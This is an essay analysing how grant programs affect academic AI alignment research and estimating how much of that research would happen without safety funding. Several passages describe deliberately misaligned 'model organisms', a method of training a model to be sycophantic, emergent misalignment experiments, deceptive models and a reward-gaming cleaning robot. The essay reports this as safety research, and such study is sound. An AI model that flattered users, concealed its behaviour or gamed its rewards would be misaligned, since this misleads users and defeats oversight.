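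The kind of computing a funder provides may also influence what researchers study. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analyzed 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models. Papers supported by companies' cloud or API credits used models with downloadable weights less often than other papers. Papers supported by donated hardware or time on public supercomputers used them more often, and were also more likely to modify or build on a model. The researchers controlled for year and field but treat the results as associations, since someone who already plans to test a closed model would probably ask for credits.

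Credits suit tests of whether a commercial model deceives its users, but studying what happens inside a deceptive model requires downloadable weights and a machine to run them on. A safety funder that offers mostly credits will probably get more of the first kind of study.

Finally, grants help labs keep their staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and earnings records to follow the staff of labs that had a single NIH research grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, staff were 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely not to be working in the United States. A machine learning student whose grant lapses has better-paid options, including jobs at AI companies, so universities may lose researchers to funding gaps more often than they do in biology, though those who leave may continue to work on AI safety elsewhere.

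### The four programs side by side

The table compares Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, Schmidt Sciences' 2025 and 2026 calls, and the first round of AISI's Alignment Project.

| | Coefficient Giving | NSF | Schmidt Sciences | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | Applicants, from 21 areas | Applicants, who define safety for their own system | Applicants, within a question about reasoning models (2025) or a research agenda (2026) | Applicants, from questions sorted by discipline |
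| What the funder excludes | Little outright, but three areas face a high bar | Safety as a by-product of accuracy; defense against adversaries | Broad alignment theory (2025); policy advocacy and projects led by companies (2026) | Full doctorates |
| How far the funder shapes the proposal | Somewhat: staff invite revisions | Hardly: applicants follow written rules | Somewhat: staff ask questions and publish common reasons for failure | A lot: an AISI researcher helps revise it |
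| Size | $50,000 to $5 million | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Up to $500,000 (2025); up to $5 million or more (2026) | £450,000 on average |
| Length | Six months to two years | Up to three or four years | 12 to 18 months (2025); one to three years (2026) | Six months to two years |
| How new recipients are to the subject | Mixed, with a special effort to reach newcomers | New to alignment, but most already worked on safety in their own fields | Mostly experienced in closely related work | Mixed, including some complete newcomers |

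Relabelling is easiest when a funding call covers subjects that ordinary labs already study and the funder has little contact with the project afterward. The NSF's program was therefore the most vulnerable to relabelling, and AISI's is the least vulnerable because it has research sponsors.

That protection takes a lot of staff time, which is scarce at Coefficient Giving. Protecting through the foundation's narrower topics, such as control evaluations, takes less staff time.

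Coefficient Giving is also well placed to steer researchers early in their careers, because it offers start-up packages to new professors, who should need much less than the fourfold premium that Myers estimated. According to MATS, fellows on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team may also pitch neglected work to potential grantees. These pitches can reach researchers who would never read the call for proposals.

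Schmidt Sciences' selection criteria work against steering professors toward new research. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allows junior faculty to apply but requires them to show that they can make a successful impact on the project's goals. People who have already worked on the problem can show this more easily, so the rule favors those whose research would change least. This was less of a problem in the foundation's 2025 call because reasoning models were so new that few people had already worked on them.

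A longer grant also makes it easier to change subjects. If Haas needs six months to leara new subject, an 18-month award leaves her a year for research, while a four-year award leaves her three and a half. The NSF therefore offered the best terms for changing subjects, although most of its grants went to people who didn't need to change.

When professors already do the work but lack people or equipment, a grant will most likely expand it. Most of the professors Schmidt Sciences funds are in this position. Schmidt Sciences is also considering grouping several projects on overseeing superhuman systems to speed up experiments. Whether expansion adds much depends on who else would have paid for it, so a larger lab for evaluation awareness probably adds more than a larger lab for prompt injection.

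Only the NSF's awards last nearly as long as a doctorate, so the NSF is the strongest of the four at training people. Schmidt Sciences now funds projects for up to three years, but it pays in one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones. It makes exceptions for universities that must by law secure several years of money before hiring someone. Paying yearly lets the foundation stop funding a project that has drifted back to its old subject, which discourages relabelling. But it also makes hiring a student riskier, and the NIH evidence on funding gaps suggests that this could do considerable harm.

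A professor who knows little about alignment needs both a long award and close help from alignment researchers, and none of the four programs offers both. AISI's newcomers get the help, but after two years they may have to return to their old funders, who will judge them on their work in their old subjects.

### How to measure additionality

These judgments rely on the recipients' earlier work and on studies of other fields. The funders could replace some of them with measurements.

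The most direct test would compare applicants just above and below each program's funding line, as Jacob and Lefgren did. This requires reviewers' scores and the rejected proposals, which only the funders have. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that agencies have a score for every application but usually see results only from those they funded. One earlier study of reviewers' disagreements had to work with 227 funded applications out of 2,063, so it probably left out many of the applicants on whom reviewers disagreed most.

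Someone would then have to find out which projects went ahead anyway and who paid for them, as in a follow-up of AISI's losing finalists. They would have to ask the applicants or their universities. Acknowledgments would not be enough, since 44% of the papers in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample had no funding section or acknowledgment.

Small samples are another difficulty. If about half of all projects go ahead, comparing ten applicants on each side of the funding line leaves an uncertainty of about 44 percentage points in either direction. With 100 on each side, it falls to about 14 points. No single safety program is likely to have that many close decisions, so the funders would have to combine their records. Open Philanthropy was allowed to read the NSF program's proposals and reviews, so sharing is possible. Programs that invite weak applicants to revise their proposals also need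 to keep the original scores to identify who was near the line.

Comparing a professor's topics before and after a grant would show more about whether the grant steered the research. The National Cancer Institute did a similar analysis after it called for applications on 24 neglected questions in 2011, using automated text comparison to score how relevant the applications were and how much they shifted the focus of research. For alignment, analysts would need the professor's papers from several years before and after the award, plus the original proposal.

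The three effects should leave different patterns. If Haas relabelled her work, her proposal will resemble the call but her later papers will resemble her old ones. If the grant steered her work, her later papers will resemble the proposal and differ from her old ones. If the grant expanded her lab, her old papers will already be close to the proposal, and she will publish more papers like them or papers with larger experiments.

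Relabelling changes a paper's vocabulary, which can make text comparison unreliable. When Myers ran the official medical indexing software on his own abstract, it treated "elasticity" as the physical property of a material that springs back. Analysts could reduce the problem by comparing the models, data and experiments in each paper and ignoring the introduction. Research can also continue after its label is removed. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how the NIH's award reviews in 2025 changed what the US government counts as minority health research.

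The test also needs a comparison group, because the whole field moved toward language models after ChatGPT. Suppose 30% of Haas's papers were about language models before her grant and 70% afterward. If similar professors without a grant went from 30% to 60%, the grant accounts for at most 10 points of her 40-point increase. Even those 10 points might not be due to the grant if she applied because she had already decided to change subject. Drafts and preprints from before the application would help show whether she had.

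The third design would use the timing of the calls. Funders asked for different topics in different years, so researchers could check whether papers on a topic increased after funders requested it. Suppose annual papers on control evaluations rise from 10 to 30 after a call, while papers on a similar topic that no funder requested rise from 10 to 20. The call might then account for 10 of the 20 additional papers on control evaluations. People outside the foundations could do this analysis because it needs only public data on the dates and topics of the calls, and a good classification of preprints by subject.

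Funders don't choose topics at random, though. Coefficient Giving expanded its technical grants partly because models had become capable enough for new experiments, and those capabilities would have attracted researchers even without a call. Several funders also asked for similar research within a few years. Myers avoided this overlap in one analysis by using only medical subjects that appeared in no more than one call. Few alignment topics would meet that condition, since oversight and deception now appear on several funders' lists.

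People may also react before the official date. *Science under Threat?* (2026) tracked the topics that American economists chose as their universities announced hiring freezes, layoffs or cuts to doctoral admissions after losing federal money. In the three months before the announcement, the share of papers on the topics under study fell by 4.8 percentage points at 53 such universities, relative to other universities. An analyst who used those months as the baseline would have missed the drop. Professors who hear that a call for safety proposals is coming might start early, or delay a project until they can ask for money.

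Coefficient Giving's 2025 call could help analysts avoid some of these problems. It listed 21 areas in the same document on the same date, starring eight, discouraging three and leaving ten unmarked, so analysts could compare the starred areas with the unmarked ones. The foundation may have starred areas that were already growing, so they would also have to compare growth before the call. They would have to wait for results, because a two-year project that started in late 2025 will still be producing papers in 2028.

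## How much academic alignment research is free: the 2020 estimate and a new calculation

Funders have to choose their next grants before those papers appear, so for now they can only estimate how much academic alignment research is free. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, attempted a similar estimate in July 2020 in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He concluded that academics in neighboring subjects contributed at least about as much to AI safety as the people who worked on it deliberately. A new calculation, based on counts of papers and their backers, puts the free share of recent safety papers between about half and 95%, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured.

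### Leech's estimate

Leech was responding to claims that hardly anyone worked on AI safety, such as a 2017 estimate by the careers organization 80,000 Hours of fewer than 100 people worldwide. He thought such figures left out academics who were solving related problems for other reasons. His classic example was robustness. A system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe, so a professor who fixes it to make it more useful also makes it safer.

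He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To work out how much of their research was relevant to controlling very advanced AI, he used this formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
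- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of far more advanced systems.

The first product covers capabilities research that happens to help with safety, and the second covers research that was about safety from the start.

Leech put his own values in an online model and warned that none of them was obvious. To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose C is 80%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The first product is then 0.4% and the second 0.2%, so 0.6% of academic AI research would be relevant. In a field of 90,000 people, that is equivalent to 540 researchers.

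Leech then assumed that a unit of this adjacent work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 540 to 108. A review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the dedicated community. By these figures, the two groups contribute about equally.

The match is so close only because the values were chosen to illustrate his conclusion. SL appears in both products, so halving it would halve the total, and if it were zero the size of academia would make no difference. A low value is plausible for much of what researchers call safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias, data poisoning and explainable machine learning among the main themes of some 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Leech acknowledged that the relevance of mainstream work could be close to zero if short-term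 and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem.

He meant the 80% discount to be harsh. He also left out some advantages of universities, such as experienced researchers who can train junior ones, because he wanted a lower bound.

But Leech sorted university work by motive, not by who paid for it, so his estimate doesn't measure how much research was free. He guessed that a third of the dedicated work took place at universities, which would mean about 37 researchers in a community of 110. University fellowships or ordinary science grants may have supported some of them, at no cost to safety funders. His academic total could also include people paid by safety funders, such as recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants who didn't belong to the safety community.

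### Objections to the estimate

A commenter called Buck thought the core problems need people deliberately working on them, and gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He estimated that the dedicated community was doing about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

Buck pointed out that this implies a discount much larger than 80%. With the invented values above, it would be 91%. If 110 dedicated researchers produce 70% of the value, the remaining 30% is what another 47 dedicated researchers would produce. Since 540 adjacent researchers produce that 30%, each has about 9% of the effect of a dedicated one.

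He also thought Leech's own examples counted against him. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from the previous two decades, then named two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 that seemed more significant. One of these was on mesa-optimizers, trained models that pursue goals of their own, which may differ from the ones their developers intended. Leech replied that he had happened across the nine and that there were probably many more. That is a fair defense of the list, but it means his total depends almost entirely on the formula.

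Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours objected instead that nearly every cause benefits from research done for other reasons, so a donor choosing between causes should downgrade AI safety only if it benefits more than the others do. Another commenter said it would be weird to call animal welfare well supported just because many academics study animals. Leech answered that the absolute amount of such research matters too, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of capable newcomers are about to join them.

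Safety's share of conference papers has grown about twelvefold since 2020, so by that measure academics did join the field. Leech had predicted that work driven by ordinary academic incentives could eventually exceed the dedicated effort, and one of his critics strongly agreed with that part. Another commenter had expected general AI research to help less and less with alignment as the field branched out, unless alignment became one of its main subjects. Alignment is now closer to being one than it was in 2020.

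After reading the replies, Leech decided that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." He also asked for any measure of output that could replace his headcount.

### A formula for the free share

Papers are one such measure, and the conference count shows how many had a safety backer. The free share can be calculated from three numbers:

- *f* is the share of safety papers that have a safety backer.
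- *a* is the additionality of that backing, here the share of backed papers that would not exist without it.
- *q* is the share of the other papers that are induced output.

The papers that depend on safety money are then *fa* (backed papers that needed their backing) plus (1 − *f*)*q* (papers without a backer that earlier funding made possible). The rest are free:

free share = 1 − *fa* − (1 − *f*)*q*

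*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that in 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text had a safety-motivated backer, so *f* is 0.157. If only 30% of those 150 needed their backing and safety money induced none of the other 804, safety money accounts for 45 papers, and 95% of the 954 are free. If 90% of the 150 needed their backing and safety money induced 40% of the other 804, it accounts for 457 papers (135 plus 322), and only 52% are free.

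| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 62% |
| *a* = 0.6 | 91% | 74% | 57% |
| *a* = 0.9 | 86% | 69% | 52% |

Both *a* and *q* are assumptions, and *q* affects the free share far more. Raising *q* by 0.1 lowers the free share by 8.4 percentage points, while the same increase in *a* lowers it by only 1.6. If every backed paper had needed its backing but none of the rest was induced, 84% of the papers would still be free. Most of the economic research on grants is about *a*, so it can't narrow the range much.

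The value of *f* is also uncertain. It is a lower bound because the count missed some funders. If *f* were 28%, the two extreme results would fall to 92% and 46%.

The count also includes company labs as backers, but a Google DeepMind paper is neither academic nor dependent on a foundation. Suppose company staff wrote 50 of the 150 papers and would have done so anyway, while 90% of the other 100 needed safety money. Then *a*, the share of all 150 that needed safety money, is 0.6, not 0.9. The 804 also include company papers, so we can't yet use the formula to calculate the free share for universities alone.

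The right value of *a* also depends on whose money disappears. In the formula, all safety funders are missing at once, so *a* should probably be higher than a study of a single funder, like Jacob and Lefgren's, would suggest.

To estimate *q*, someone would have to go through the 804 papers and imagine what would have happened to each without any safety funding. People who have tried something similar found it hard. One compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, was asked about some of the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks's papers. The compiler was inclined to leave them out because he thought they would have been written even if nobody were motivated by that kind of safety, but he added, "maybe that's wrong?" Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, so the motive may have mattered more than it appeared to from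 the papers.

The compiler's test is also stricter than the one *q* requires, because it removes the motive and not just the money. If only the money were gone, there would still be worried professors, and some would pay their students from ordinary grants. A paper that passes the compiler's test is therefore free, but one that fails it may be free as well.

### Interpretability and model organisms

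Even if 80% of safety papers were free, a funder would need to know their subjects to tell whether any of them could replace the paper it was about to pay for.

Interpretability looks like the best candidate for a free substitute. It is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 papers, and it has attracted many academics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, has 27 authors, 18 of whom list a university affiliation. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) attributes the demand for this research to people wanting to understand the language models they use in medicine or law. It counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, 3.7 times the previous number, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

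However, much of this growth may be induced. Language researchers were studying the insides of models before the safety community took an interest, but *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites evidence that the newer mechanistic community accounts for much of the recent growth. It also describes MATS as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. According to Transformer, Hendrycks called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right on both points, *q* is high for interpretability, but the funder would lose little if the induced papers disappeared.

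Interpretability research also serves different purposes. A commenter on Leech's essay, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, thought that over 90% of explainability research at the time did very little to reveal how models work. Much of it aimed to increase users' trust, often with attractive pictures. Such pictures may reassure a doctor, but a funder who wants to know whether a model is concealing something needs a method that works even when the model's behavior looks fine.

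If 60% of the 657 papers are free and each is worth a fifth of a paper aimed at the funder's problem, as in Leech's discount, then academia has provided the equivalent of 79 such papers. That would be a good reason for the funder to consider other options before paying for more.

Model organisms, the models that researchers misalign on purpose, are the opposite case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when a model misbehaves naturally, researchers often don't know what it is really doing, but if they caused the fault themselves, they can measure whether a treatment helps. To make one of its organisms, the paper trains a model on examples in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model has become sycophantic if it then also confirms incorrect answers.

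The three conferences have accepted five papers on model organisms since 2019. Even if all five were free and perfectly relevant, they would replace only five dedicated papers.

More of this work appears outside the conferences. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject (medicine, finance or sports). The models answered each of 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, and between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described this effect, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehavior.

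A doctoral student on a university fellowship can now afford to do research like this. Her paper would look free, but it would rely on methods that other people developed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* follows a 2023 proposal by Hubinger and colleagues for using small datasets to produce clear, controlled failures. Evan Hubinger is a safety researcher, and there is no obvious commercial reason to publish instructions for making a model worse. So *q* could be close to 1 for model organisms even if no safety funder paid for any of the newer papers.

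The overall free share barely reflects cases like this because there are so few papers on these subjects. If all 48 papers on scheming, control and model organisms depended on safety money, the free share of all safety papers would be only two percentage points lower than if none did.

A surplus in one subject also can't always make up for a shortage in another. A commenter on Leech's essay pointed out that some parts of safety research can replace each other, while others are needed together. Two methods of supervising a strong model may be alternatives, in which case it is fine to neglect one. But a researcher who invents a way of detecting deception needs a deceptive model to test it on. If universities produced many detectors for free and nobody built such a model, another detector would add very little.

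### Relevance and delay

Leech's discount can also be applied to the new calculation by counting each paper that depends on safety money fully and each free paper as a fifth of a paper. Free papers then provide 80% of the value if they make up 95% of all papers, but only 18% if they make up 52%. Buck estimated that the dedicated community did 70% of the work, which would leave 30% for everyone else. That falls within this range, although he divided the work by who did it rather than who funded it.

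This treatment is too simple, since a control paper written on an ordinary science grant is worth as much as one funded by a safety foundation. A better calculation would rate each paper's relevance separately. The conference count considered doing this for catastrophic risk, but found that language models were poor at it and that human judgments sometimes contradicted each other.

People still disagree about relevance, although the technology has changed since Leech wrote. In June 2026 the post *PSA* argued that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and that most of the safety community did less direct work such as evaluations, control and policy. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a few hundred people did direct alignment work. He expects many techniques for current systems, including interpretability and attacks that expose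 bad behavior, to remain important for stronger ones, so in Leech's terms he thinks SL is fairly high.

Another commenter summarized the opposing view without fully endorsing it: people who want to align today's models will choose methods that work because the models are weak, and those methods may fail on a superintelligent system. The disagreement therefore depends on whether advanced AI will resemble current models closely enough for the lessons to transfer. Christiano himself thinks that machine learning researchers underrate foundational work and methods that could scale indefinitely. So even someone who values incremental research can doubt that universities will do enough of this work.

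A free paper can also be worth less because it arrives later. Suppose Haas would eventually have studied concealment on an ordinary grant, but the foundation's $500,000 lets her finish two years earlier. If the value of the result halves with each year of delay because developers keep releasing stronger models, the later version would be worth a quarter as much. The grant has then added three-quarters of the paper's value, so *a* for this paper should be 0.75 rather than zero.

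The same applies to induced output. Companies would probably have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback eventually, because they wanted useful chatbots. Safety researchers developed it earlier, which gave everyone more time to find its faults but may also have brought forward the products that depend on it. Counting all such research as free because it was bound to happen leaves out both effects.

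### What happens when a funder withdraws

The free share describes the average paper, but a foundation usually has to decide whether to make one more grant. If *a* is 0.9 and *q* is zero, 86% of safety papers are free, yet nine out of ten backed papers would not exist without their backing. It would therefore be a mistake for a foundation to stop funding because 86% of the work happens anyway.

The effect of the next grant also depends on how much work others have done on the same subject. If Haas's $500,000 produces three papers, they would add less than half a percent to the 657 on interpretability, but a third to the nine on control. The first papers on a subject are often worth more than later ones, because they show other people how to work on it.

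If one funder withdraws, others may replace some of its funding. Suppose Coefficient Giving funded 90 of the 150 papers from 2026, and that without it other safety funders would have used new money to pay for 30 of the 90. If 90% of the remaining 60 needed the money, 54 papers would disappear, or about 6% of the year's total. If the other funders instead paid for the 30 by dropping 30 projects of their own, the loss would be about 81 papers. The smaller figure is more plausible when other funders have money to spare, and the larger one when they are already turning down good applicants, as the UK's AI Security Institute was.

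If all safety funders stopped tomorrow, academic alignment research would shrink in stages. In the pessimistic case, where 52% of papers are free, the 135 papers that needed the funders' backing would be lost first, once current grants ran out. The 322 induced papers would not disappear at the same time, because their authors have already learned the subject and professors already take it seriously. So for a foundation planning next year's budget, at least 86% of the papers are free in the short run, even on the pessimistic assumptions.

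Over a longer period, some of the induced output would probably fade. Today's MATS fellows will be supervising doctoral students in the 2030s, and without the program there would be fewer supervisors. A subject might not survive this if it relies on a steady supply of people from outside universities rather than on students trained there. So a funder could cut its training programs, see no fall in the number of papers for several years, and wrongly conclude that the programs had been unnecessary.

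### The case for counting on universities

The case that academic alignment research is still mostly free starts with the 804 papers that had no visible backer. The free share would fall below half only if *q* or *f* were larger than in the pessimistic case. There is a good argument that *q* is much smaller than that, since ChatGPT would probably have drawn many professors to the subject even if safety funders had never made it respectable.

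The induced papers also depend less on safety-motivated funding than they appear to. If a MATS alumnus takes one of a university's few doctoral places and writes about interpretability, the paper counts as induced because its author would otherwise have done something else. But without the alumnus, another student might have taken the place and written about interpretability too, leaving the field no worse off.

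Funding that isn't motivated by safety is also plentiful. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry directly funded only 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022, and that public and nonprofit institutions were the main supporters of AI research. Those nonprofits include safety foundations, but they are far too small to have provided most of the funding.

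Commercial incentives also encourage academics to work on alignment. In the comments on his essay, Leech quoted an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel about a robot that cleans houses. If its designers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody will buy the robot until its designers solve a small alignment problem by finding a better way to give it goals. Professors and students who want their work to be used have a reason to help them.

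This incentive is much weaker for failures that customers don't notice. Leech also saw a danger that solving alignment for weak systems might encourage companies to build stronger ones on which the solution doesn't work.

### The case against

A sceptic can accept these points about the number of papers and still deny that universities will do the most important work for free. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organizations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Even the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program mostly funded projects on machines and how to control them.

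Academics also have good reasons to choose other subjects. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* thought interpretability is popular because researchers can define a clear project and quickly find out whether it worked. He said this isn't true of most research that could help align superintelligent systems, and he called that research "utterly soul grinding". A doctoral student who needs three papers in five years would be taking a serious risk by choosing such work. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical safety research plausibly won't be done without people who care about safety, while experimental research is more likely to happen anyway.

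Company research doesn't fill these gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and that companies had published little on the safety of agents by March 2025. Universities that follow companies' interests will therefore add most to the subjects that already have the most papers.

Useful results may also fail to reach the people who need them. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Someone in AI ethics may already have a good method for finding out what a model has learned about its users, but a safety researcher who never works with her might spend a year reinventing it. Leech's SL measures how much research could help with long-term safety, but the amount that does help may be much smaller.

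The sceptic's best evidence is that the conferences had almost no papers on control or model organisms. The number of safety papers there grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, with no obvious shortage of students or ideas, but only 14 of the 2,328 were on these two subjects. Some of the missing papers exist as preprints, and reviewers may have rejected others. But control experiments don't require a company's largest models, and the idea of control had been public for more than two years before the 2026 conferences. If ordinary academic incentives were enough to produce this research, they should have produced more of it by now.
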